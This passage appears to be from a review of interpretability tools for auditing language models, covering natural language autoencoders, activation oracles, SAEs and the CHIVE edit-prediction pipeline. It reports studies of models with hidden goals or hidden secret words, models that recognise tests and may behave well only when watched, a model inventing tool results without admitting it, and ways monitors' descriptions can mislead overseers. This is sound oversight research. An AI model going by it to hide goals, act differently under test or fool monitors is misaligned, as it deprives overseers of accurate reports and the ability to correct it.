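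In each of five transcripts, with replies in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, the descriptions referred to the eventual language well before the model wrote in it, and hardly ever to other foreign languages. The model seemed to fix on the idea that the user was really a native speaker of that language.

The researchers therefore hypothesized that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the replies in the original language. The model would then have learned to guess a user's "real" language from small cues. They searched the data and found examples that matched.

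The faulty examples are good evidence of the cause even if some details in the descriptions were wrong. A search for replies in a different language from their prompts might have found them without an NLA, but somebody would have had to think of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that an activation oracle would have helped, because they can't imagine what question they would have asked it. An oracle might also have answered yes to a question about Russian because the question suggested that answer.

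### Themes and details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the invented details in NLA descriptions confabulations. For example, one description correctly identified a text's subject as Korean historical records but named a chronicle that the text didn't mention.

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are usually more accurate about themes than about details. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) found that the Opus 4.6 NLA's statements were true of the text 64% of the time when they concerned a theme, 28% when they named something such as a person, and 24% when they gave a specific detail.

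As rules of thumb, the researchers look for themes in the descriptions and give little weight to single claims. They trust a claim more if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring words, because recurring claims turned out to be true more often. They check statements about the text against the text itself and try to confirm anything important by another method.

Repetition is weaker evidence than it seems, because neighbouring activations have much in common and the same verbalizer describes all of them, so it may well repeat a mistake. The researchers could test these rules only on statements about the text, so they don't know how often the descriptions are right about a model's plans or suspicions, which auditors most want to learn about.

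### Checking the descriptions by other means

In another test, Anthropic's researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool.

The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributed to what the model wrote. The graph supported the same conclusion as the first method. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model read the problem, and it influenced the answer more than the tool's result did.

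The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the point where the model wrote its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive the user. Someone who only searched the descriptions for "deception" could easily have concluded that the model had planned it.

The researchers also tested whether editing a description changed the model's behaviour. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". The description at the end of that line suggested that the model would end the next line with "rabbit". They rewrote the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. When this change was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The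 method worked only about half the time, but it shows that the description was connected to something that affected the output.

It is harder to check whether a model suspects that it is being tested, which matters because a model that recognises tests may behave well only in tests. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers described the activations at 50 random points in each reply and counted the reply if at least one description referred to an evaluation. This happened on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark and in 16% of tests of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, although the model never wrote in the destructive-action tests that it suspected anything. The rate was below 1% in ordinary conversations with users.

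Nobody can observe what a model believes, so the researchers tested how the measure changed under different conditions. It rose when they steered the model's activations towards a direction associated with being tested and fell when they steered the other way. It also tended to fall when they made the test prompts more realistic, although several of those differences were small enough to be noise.

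Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that these results don't show that the model believes it is being tested. Its activations might reflect only that a prompt looks artificial or has the format of a benchmark, and the measure would respond in the same way. The objection is fair, but a model that internally distinguishes artificial prompts from real ones could still behave differently in tests, so an overseer has a reason to make the tests more realistic in either case.

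### Auditing agents with and without NLAs

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave NLAs to AI agents that were auditing the model from the 2025 exercise, which Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in reward models. To win, an agent had to discover that the model's odd behavior came from information it had learned about these flaws. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time, while agents without one won less than 3%, even if they had other interpretability tools.

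In a typical successful case, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read the NLA's descriptions of the reply. Some of them linked the habit to known reward-model biases, a link the SAE had not provided. NLAs didn't help agents find significantly more of the individual habits.

A success rate of 12% to 15% is low, but an auditor can run many agents. Ten independent attempts with a 13% chance each would include at least one success 75% of the time, compared with 26% if each had a 3% chance. But the attempts may not be independent, and an auditor who didn't know the answer would have to recognise a correct report among the ten.

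The researchers also had knowledge that an auditor of an unfamiliar model would lack. Each NLA reads one layer of the model, and they chose a layer near the middle because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias there. Descriptions from an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned specific habits but not reward models, so an auditor who picked that layer would have missed the connection.

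The verbalizer began as a copy of the audited model, so it had already learned from the planted documents about reward models. The researchers did this on purpose because they would do the same with a real model, and they think the training drew out what the model had already learned. But the descriptions may partly reflect what the verbalizer itself had learned from the documents, as well as what was in each activation.

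### Does rebuilding an activation verify the description?

An auditor could use the reconstructor to check a single claim by deleting it from a description and seeing whether the rebuilt activation gets worse. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this, deleting true claims worsened the rebuilt activation more on average than deleting false ones. But the results for single descriptions varied so much that they consider this only a weak check.

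Zhang and Turner tested how inaccurate an NLA's descriptions can be while still scoring well. They trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using summaries written by Claude for the initial training. They asked it for ordinary summaries for one NLA and for summaries in which every statement was false for the other.

| Initial summaries | FVE after training | Statements true of the text |
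|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The scores were nearly equal, although one NLA made true statements about ten times as often as the other. Joint training also reduced the ordinary NLA's share of true statements, from 21% after the initial summaries to 7.6% at the end.

One possible reason is that the false summaries still usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. Earlier research had found that the final paragraph of a description, which covers that word, matters far more for the reconstruction than the rest. The verbalizer could therefore invent almost everything else without making the reconstruction much worse.

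Joint training did remove text that didn't help the reconstructor. In another experiment, Claude ended every summary with a statement that Carthage must be destroyed, and the verbalizer learned to do the same. The statement disappeared within 100 rounds of joint training, probably because it took up space and was the same for every activation. A false statement that varies with the text may survive because it can still help the reconstructor tell activations apart.

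In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested a released NLA for the same small model by changing one claim at a time to a false alternative. This made the reconstruction detectably worse for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. The true share is probably higher, because the test also missed much of what was known to be in the activations. But the reconstruction held up under paraphrasing and failed when Dingeto hid the content words, which suggests that it depended on the general subject rather than particular facts.

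The verbalizer may not be the only cause of this. Dingeto also trained simple classifiers to read the activations directly, and they were about a third as good at recovering specific facts as at recovering the general subject. If an activation doesn't contain a detail, the verbalizer can only leave it out or guess.

Dingeto found a different problem in small artificial models, where the content of every text was known exactly. In all five ordinary training runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed a private code, in which the reconstruction depended on false wording. Most of that dependence disappeared with a reconstructor that hadn't been trained alongside the verbalizer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes in their own NLAs, so Dingeto's result shows that the training method can produce private codes, but not that every NLA develops one.

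*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth from the descriptions. If a verbalizer swapped the words "honest" and "deceptive" in everything it wrote, and the reconstructor swapped them back before rebuilding the activation, the score would be the same, but the descriptions would mislead readers.

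Denamganaï then measured what a reader can learn from real descriptions. A language model received the NLA's description of an activation from the end of a conversation. It also saw one true account of the conversation and up to eight false ones, each of which changed one or two facts. It had to pick the true account. Because a reader can sometimes spot the true account without any evidence, Denamganaï repeated the test with descriptions from the wrong conversation. The gain from the right description is:

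gain = (*A* − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

*A* is the reader's score with the right description, and *A*₀ is the score with the wrong one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Qwen2.5-7B, *A*₀ was 0.563 and *A* was 0.615, a gain of 12%. For the larger Gemma-3-12B, the gain was about 25%. Readers who had the transcript gained 92% to 100%. The comparison favours the transcript a little, because another model had already used the transcript to discard false accounts that weren't clearly false.

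The reader did much better at telling which conversation a description came from, scoring 0.857 for Qwen. So the descriptions are good enough to identify a conversation, but a reader can rarely tell from them what happened in it. An auditor can learn what happened by reading the transcript, so it matters more whether NLAs reveal things that the transcript leaves out.

Denamganaï tested one such case. The two models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, and the reader had to judge whether the hint had caused the answer. Given one answer that the hint had caused and one that it hadn't, a simple classifier that read the activations ranked them correctly 72% to 87% of the time, depending on the model and the questions. But none of the 1,095 descriptions mentioned a hint. Denamganaï read the activations at only one point, just before the answer, so descriptions from elsewhere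 might have been more informative. *Would this change your answer?* also found that NLAs did not help predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour.

Šekrst and Geld give an example of the general difficulty. Suppose a description states that an activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the mention of those words alone. The claim about softening bad news, which is what an auditor cares about, could then be wrong without affecting the score.

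They also argue that the advice to confirm a description by other means fails where it is most needed. Researchers could look for faulty training data to explain the Russian replies, but they have no comparable record of whether a model secretly intends to deceive them. This problem is serious, but auditors can sometimes get around it. If a description suggests a hidden goal, an auditor can create situations in which a model with that goal would act differently from one without it. That won't work if the model conceals the goal in every situation the auditor can set up.

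Most of these critical experiments used small models with publicly released NLAs. The NLA for Opus 4.6 produced true statements far more often than Zhang and Turner's, though its reconstruction score (FVE) was lower, at 0.61. The experiments therefore don't establish how often Anthropic's descriptions are wrong, but they do show that a high reconstruction score is not a reason to believe an NLA's descriptions.

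### More training doesn't always help

If the score were a good guide to usefulness, training an NLA for longer should make it better at every auditing task. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this on Qwen3-8B. Over the first 100 rounds of training, the NLAs improved on every test. Over the next 400, the reconstruction went on improving, but the results of the tests diverged:

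- The NLAs continued to get better at revealing a secret word that the model had learned to hide.
- They got no better at showing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer.
- They got worse at revealing when the author of a passage had lived, and at showing how the model had solved a maths problem.

Bazzani and Mossing suggest that information that matters more for the reconstruction displaces information that matters less, even if an auditor would have preferred the latter.

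The researchers also used another model to check the descriptions and reward true claims during the last 50 rounds of training. This made the claims substantially more accurate without much harm elsewhere. But when they rewarded true claims throughout training, the descriptions became vague, which made them less likely to be wrong but also less informative to an auditor. The ordinary NLA placed a Korean-language event at two American universities that the text didn't appear to mention, while the NLA rewarded throughout training described an academic event, probably at a university, that involved Korean language or culture.

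In one of their experiments with NLAs, they asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of an English essay's author. They removed texts that gave the answer away. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. The activations therefore seem to contain information that the model doesn't use well when asked directly.

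But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen from the text alone. An overseer who wanted to know these things could give the text to a stronger model instead of using the NLA. This won't work if the audited model is the strongest one available, or if the text doesn't contain the answer.

In another of Bazzani and Mossing's tests, the model had to look something up with a broken tool, and it made up a result without admitting it. The descriptions of the invented passage sometimes referred to "mock" or "fake" records, while descriptions of transcripts without an invention did so only about 1% of the time. Such descriptions could help an overseer notice made-up results, but the results of the test varied so much between training runs that the researchers didn't use it to compare NLAs.

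### Describing what changed between two versions

NLAs may be more useful when an auditor has an earlier version of the model. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave the same prompt to a model and to a version of it that had been trained further. They subtracted one activation from the other and had the verbalizer describe the difference.

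They first checked that the verbalizer could handle this kind of arithmetic. With words, for example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" should give something close to "queen". The verbalizer's descriptions of such combinations named the expected word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word.

They then used 20 versions of each of four models, all of which had learned to hide a secret word. The descriptions of the differences revealed the word for most of them. The most informative activations came before the user's message, so an auditor could look for a change without waiting for the model to write anything.

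Blasi Núñez and colleagues also tried the method on models that had become harmful in many situations after training on a narrow kind of bad advice. It did better than a black-box baseline but worse than the best methods for comparing models. Subtraction may suit NLAs because it removes much of what the two versions have in common, so less of the description is about the ordinary text.

### Misleading labels and false confidence

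SAE labels can be as misleading as an NLA's prose. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), DeLeeuw, Chawla and colleagues examined features with deception-related labels while models played a game in which lying helped them win. The features rarely became active when the models lied, so an overseer relying on them would have missed most of the lies. Steering with more than 100 of these features didn't stop the lying either.

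Barez and colleagues warn in their survey that a partial understanding of a model can give people false confidence in it. An NLA gives only a partial view. It reads one layer, and it writes hundreds of tokens (words or word fragments) for every activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every point in a transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens, so auditors have to choose which points to examine. The verbalizer may also be unable to put some information into words. For instance, a model with a hidden trigger might be unable to describe the trigger even though another method could detect it.

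In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, the model sometimes wrote openly that it suspected a test, but the NLA measure detected suspicion less often than a plain reading of the replies did. This was because the 50 random points seldom fell in the passage where the model stated its suspicion. Even the descriptions of words next to that passage showed no suspicion.

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and uses a method that finds such a goal 13% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 9%:

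(0.10 × 0.87) / (0.10 × 0.87 + 0.90) ≈ 0.088

An auditor may have read hundreds of fluent descriptions and feel that she knows the model well, but she has almost no more reason to trust it than when she started.

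## Predicting how a model's behaviour changes when the prompt changes

An auditor who thinks she understands a model can test her understanding by changing a prompt and predicting how the model will respond. This is a test of counterfactual simulatability. Anyone can score it by running the changed prompt and comparing the response with her prediction, without knowing why the model behaved as it did.

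### Predictions by people

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran the first experiments designed to isolate the effect of explanations on people's predictions of a model's behaviour. The 32 participants were students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

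In one test, students studied 16 of a model's predictions and then predicted its output on new cases. They then studied the same 16 with explanations and repeated their predictions. In the other test, they saw a case, the model's prediction and an edited version of the case, and predicted the model's output for the edited version. They did this first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one. The researchers balanced the cases so that students couldn't do well by giving the correct answer or by assuming that the edit didn't change the model's prediction.

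Only two of the five kinds of explanation clearly helped. LIME, a feature-attribution method, improved students' predictions about the income model by 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 20), from about 71%. Explanations that showed a similar case from the model's training improved predictions about edited cases by 10 points (1 to 18), from about 63%. No method clearly helped with film reviews. The evidence for the two improvements is weak. The researchers made 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one significant result. No group repeated the test without explanations, so practice may also account for part of the gains.

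To predict the effect of an edit, a person needs to know what the model's prediction depended on, not just what was enough to produce it. In one failure, the model rated a review that began "A bittersweet film" as positive, and an edited version that began "A teary film" as negative. One explanation listed the word "bittersweet" as a condition that made a positive prediction likely, but this didn't help people predict the rating of the edited review, which no longer contained the word.

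Language models can explain their answers in sentences, which might better convey how those answers would change with the prompt. Chen and colleagues tested explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on factual yes-or-no questions. People used each model's explanations to predict its answers to related questions, and were right 81% to 84% of the time for GPT-4 and 77% of the time for GPT-3.5. It made little difference whether the model wrote its reasons before or after its answer. But the study didn't measure how often people would have predicted correctly without the explanations.

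*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, a later study, did measure this and found a tiny gain. In the study, 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to altered questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions in 700. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some participants abandoned a correct prediction because of a plausible detail in the explanation that did not affect the model's next answer.

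The same study also tested two AI judges on the task. Explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 points and the stronger one's by about 15. The judges could decline to make a prediction, so part of this gain may come from the judges answering more often. On the questions that people also answered, the AI judge made the same prediction as the human participants only about 60% of the time, which is a reason not to treat AI predictors as stand-ins for people.

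Most of the newer evidence nevertheless comes from AI predictors. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. A panel of five models then predicted each model's decision on a similar case from the same data. Explanations raised their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. To compare models fairly, the researchers divided this gain by the most that was possible:

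normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, an improvement from 70% to 80% is a normalised gain of one third. The models' scores ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations were also more informative than those another model wrote for the same decision, even when the other model was stronger.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve.

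### Finding the cause of a surprising answer

In these studies, the researchers decided in advance which decisions to explain and which changes to try. CHIVE, the pipeline introduced in *Would this change your answer?* in August 2026, instead searches for odd behaviour in ordinary use and then looks for the cause. (The name stands for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits.)

In the researchers' main example, a user asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to explain an animation script. The script contained a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds the result down and adds the second number. With the inputs 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, Gemma made the mistake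 in only 1 of 30 responses, so the names "max" and "min" had evidently caused most of the errors.

CHIVE reaches such findings in four steps:

1. The model under study answers thousands of prompts, 30 times each. Most of the prompts come from real conversations between users and chatbots.
2. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour. It also writes a yes-or-no question that another model can use to count how often the behaviour occurs.
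3. The investigator edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways and measures how each edit changes the rate.
4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation, and the pipeline discards the weakly supported ones.

The researchers don't assume the written explanations are true, and this example shows why. When the prompt asked Gemma to look for bugs in the function, the rate of the mistake fell from 87% to 43%. The investigator still rejected the idea that Gemma was avoiding mention of a bug in order to be helpful. The request to look for bugs may have worked for some other reason, but the investigator should have given more weight to an edit that halved the rate of the mistake.

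The test therefore uses only the measured rates. Each claim in it asserts that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. If *r*₀ is the rate with the original prompt and *r*₁ the rate with the edited one, the researchers label the claim as follows:

true if |*r*₁ − *r*₀| ≥ 50 points

false if |*r*₁ − *r*₀| ≤ 15 points

They leave out everything in between, including the request to look for bugs, which shifted the rate by 44 points. The wide gap is sensible because the rates are noisy. When a behaviour occurs about half the time, two batches of 30 responses to the same prompt can easily differ by 20 points. Each false claim comes from an idea that the investigator thought worth testing, so the false claims are not silly.

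The researchers also removed claims with a vague cause, edits that changed several things at once, and results they couldn't reproduce. For Gemma, this reduced the number of claims from 4,433 to 1,294.

### Predictors with and without interpretability tools

The researchers gave an AI predictor the transcript and a claim, and asked how likely the claim was to be true. Some predictors could also use one tool up to five times. With an activation oracle, the predictor chose a stretch of the transcript and asked a question about it. With an SAE or an NLA, it chose up to 32 positions in the text per call. The SAE returned the most active features at each position, and the NLA returned a description for each position.

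The table gives the results for Gemma. Each score is the chance that the predictor rated a randomly chosen true claim more likely than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Evidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
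| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two made Gemini's predictions much worse. The researchers also found no improvement on a second model, Qwen3-8B, or when they restored the claims they had filtered out. Varying the number of tool calls and text positions didn't help, nor did having a newer Claude model spend a night improving the prompts for each tool.

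This result is more convincing because the researchers had good reason to look hard for a benefit. All four had helped to develop activation oracles, and three had helped to develop NLAs.

The tools also failed to help when the model reasoned before answering, even though its reasoning could leave out the cause of its answer. In one case, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 responses, and its reasoning trace attributed the choice to the show's popularity. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

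### Why the tools didn't help

Each claim in this test links a feature of the prompt to a behaviour. The tools' output usually mentioned both, but the predictor already had both in the transcript. It needed evidence of whether the feature caused the behaviour. The researchers examined the NLA's output most closely for this evidence. Among 479 claims where editing the prompt did change the behaviour, they found a description that stated the causal link for only three (0.6%). Including descriptions of every position in the text raised the figure only to 1.2%, so choosing different positions would hardly have helped.

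Vaguer hints were common. At least one description supported the link for 47% of the true claims, but also for 30% of the false claims. Adding these hints to the predictions from the transcript raised the score by only 0.001.

The tools changed the predictor's estimates, sometimes for the better. For example, a user asked for the best small model for building a chatbot, and Gemma recommended one that can't generate text. The predictor estimated how likely Gemma was to stop doing so if the user added that the chatbot had to reply in natural language. The NLA's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that can generate text from models that can't. The predictor concluded that the added requirement would change nothing and lowered its estimate from 50% to 25%. This was more accurate, because Gemma did not stop.

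In another case, a user asked what goals people set on Twitch, a streaming site, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the goals of a channel called "xqc". That name appeared in the prompt only once, as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and the behaviour disappeared when the researchers changed the default. With the transcript alone, the predictor noticed where the name came from and gave this edit a 56% chance of working. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the NLA's descriptions referred to famous streamers. When the predictor had these descriptions too, it concluded that Gemma chose xqc because of the streamer's fame and that the default didn't matter, and its estimate fell to 32%.

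Across all the Gemma claims, the NLA mostly made Opus 4.8 more inclined to answer that an edit would have no effect. Opus 4.8's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. In signal detection terms, its ability to tell true claims from false ones hardly changed (*d′* went from about 1.26 to 1.21), but its bias towards "no effect" grew (*c* rose from 0.02 to 0.27). In earlier experiments, many explanations also failed to improve users' judgment of an AI's answers, but they made users more willing to accept those answers, whereas the NLA made Opus 4.8 more sceptical of the claims.

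### Natural behaviours and planted ones

All three kinds of tool had helped investigators in earlier tests on models with planted flaws. The researchers think the difference lies in where the evidence appears. Narrow training on a secret tends to leave unusual content in a model's activations even when the prompt is unrelated. An investigator can therefore examine the activations at the point where the model begins its reply and note any concept that appears nowhere in the conversation. For example, if a model trained to hide the word "gold" has activations that represent gold when a user asks about the weather, the investigator can identify the secret from them.

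That strategy doesn't work for the mistake about randomNum, because two ordinary words in the prompt caused it, and activity related to "max" and "min" would look normal. An overseer of a deployed model will meet both everyday errors like this one and hidden objectives acquired in training. A hidden objective might show up as something out of place, but most everyday errors probably won't. The null result therefore provides little evidence about whether the tools can find hidden objectives, which was the aim of the 2025 exercise.

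It also doesn't test whether a tool can suggest an explanation that nobody had considered, because each claim already includes a possible cause. The researchers argue that investigators rarely lack good suggestions. They took four cases in which Anthropic had used an NLA to explain a model's behaviour, including the model that answered English prompts in Russian. For each case, they described the behaviour to two older Claude models without giving the cause, and asked each model ten times for its five best guesses. In the Russian case, Claude Opus 4.1 included the faulty training data in its first three guesses all ten times, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so six times. In the other three cases, the first three guesses included the cause at least eight times out of ten.

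This only somewhat weakens the case for NLAs as a source of new ideas, because the researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, and a good description of a problem can reveal much of the solution. Someone also has to notice the behaviour first, and a tool that scans thousands of transcripts might help with that.

### What a read-only tool can't do

The predictors could read the model's activations but not change them. The researchers imposed this rule because a predictor that could edit the prompt would simply run the experiment, and one that could edit the activations could nearly do the same. The rule makes the test of prediction fair, but it excludes the methods best suited to establishing causes.

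Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment that tested what a feature does in a model. Researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found a feature for Texas active before the answer, "Austin". When they suppressed that feature and substituted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If they had been wrong about the feature's role, the answer would probably not have changed in this way. Reading the word "Texas" in a description of the activation would not have tested that role.

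Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, used interventions to study the influence of a user's suggestion, which models seldom mention. Two small models judged whether the author of a story about a personal conflict was in the wrong. When the user suggested that the author was in the wrong, the models' accuracy fell from 76.2% to 72.6% and from 72.3% to 62.5%. A search of 500 responses from each model found that only 4 from one model and 113 from the other acknowledged the suggestion.

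To trace the suggestion's influence, the researchers kept a response fixed and compared the probabilities of each next word with and without the suggestion in the prompt. They trained a small network to edit the activations to make one set of probabilities resemble the other. Many of the edits that mattered most were at the words of the question or at spaces, line breaks and punctuation. The researchers then copied the original models' activations at those places from one version of the prompt to the other, which transferred a substantial part of the suggestion's effect.

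So activations can carry information about causes in places where someone reading the transcript would be unlikely to look. But the method requires two versions of a prompt, so an overseer has to suspect the suggestion before she can trace it. Im and colleagues also didn't test whether their maps help anyone make better judgments.

### How much the null result should worry overseers

The transcript was already a good guide in this test, which left less room for a tool to help. But a score of 0.81 is well short of perfect, and in a version of the test with Qwen's reasoning visible, the tools didn't help even on claims the predictor was unsure about. Nobody knows how high a score is possible, since some effects may be unpredictable without running the experiment.

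The predictors were also AI models, and no people took part. A programmer might have used the descriptions better than Opus 4.8 did, or might have been too easily persuaded by them.

The researchers point out that the test is only a stand-in for real use, since anyone who can run the model can see what an edit to the prompt does without a tool. In the reports it publishes with new models, Anthropic uses these tools where no such check exists, for example to judge whether a model that bypassed a restriction thought it was allowed to. The mistakes CHIVE finds are mostly simpler than this, and a model may represent a complicated plan more distinctly than a careless error. The researchers still regard failure on simple, checkable behaviour as a bad sign for harder cases.

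In their own summary of *Would this change your answer?*, the researchers apply its findings to Anthropic's practice. A statement that a model believed its action was legitimate is reassuring only if the model would have held back without that belief. The tools failed to support this kind of claim about what a model would do under different conditions. The researchers recommend treating such claims as suggestive evidence until someone tests them by changing the prompt or the activations. They add that most of the case studies in Anthropic's reports don't show what a reader could have concluded from the transcript alone, so it is usually unclear how much the tools contributed.

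### Training a model to predict itself

CHIVE's experiments can also serve as training data. The researchers showed a model one of its own transcripts with a claim about an edit, and trained it to answer yes or no. They trained both Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, which investigated its own behaviour.

Both models became much better at predicting the effects of edits they hadn't seen in training, and roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8, which was given the same transcripts. The improvement also carried over to a different task, predicting whether removing a hint from a question would change their answer. However, when a user's opinion had changed the larger model's verdict on a personal conflict, the model still reported this only 11% of the time. It never reported an influence when the opinion had made no difference.

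The models don't seem to have learned to introspect. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B as Qwen itself, predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and Qwen likewise predicted Llama's behaviour as well as Llama did. An overseer might therefore get equally good predictions from a different model trained on the first model's record.

Training a model to describe its behaviour can also change that behaviour. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trains models on descriptions of their original behaviour, then checks whether their answers fit the old behaviour or the new. It reports that the answers fit the new behaviour, even though the training descriptions stay the same.

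An overseer may not think to ask about the right edit, so a model that could explain the cause of its behaviour without being asked about a specific edit would be more useful to her. The researchers therefore also trained the models to write open-ended explanations. The larger model's explanations were right about whether the hint had influenced its answer in 68% of cases, up from 59% before training. The smaller model didn't improve. On other behaviours, as mentioned earlier, the explanations misled strong predictors because they confidently described specific edits and their effects but were often wrong.
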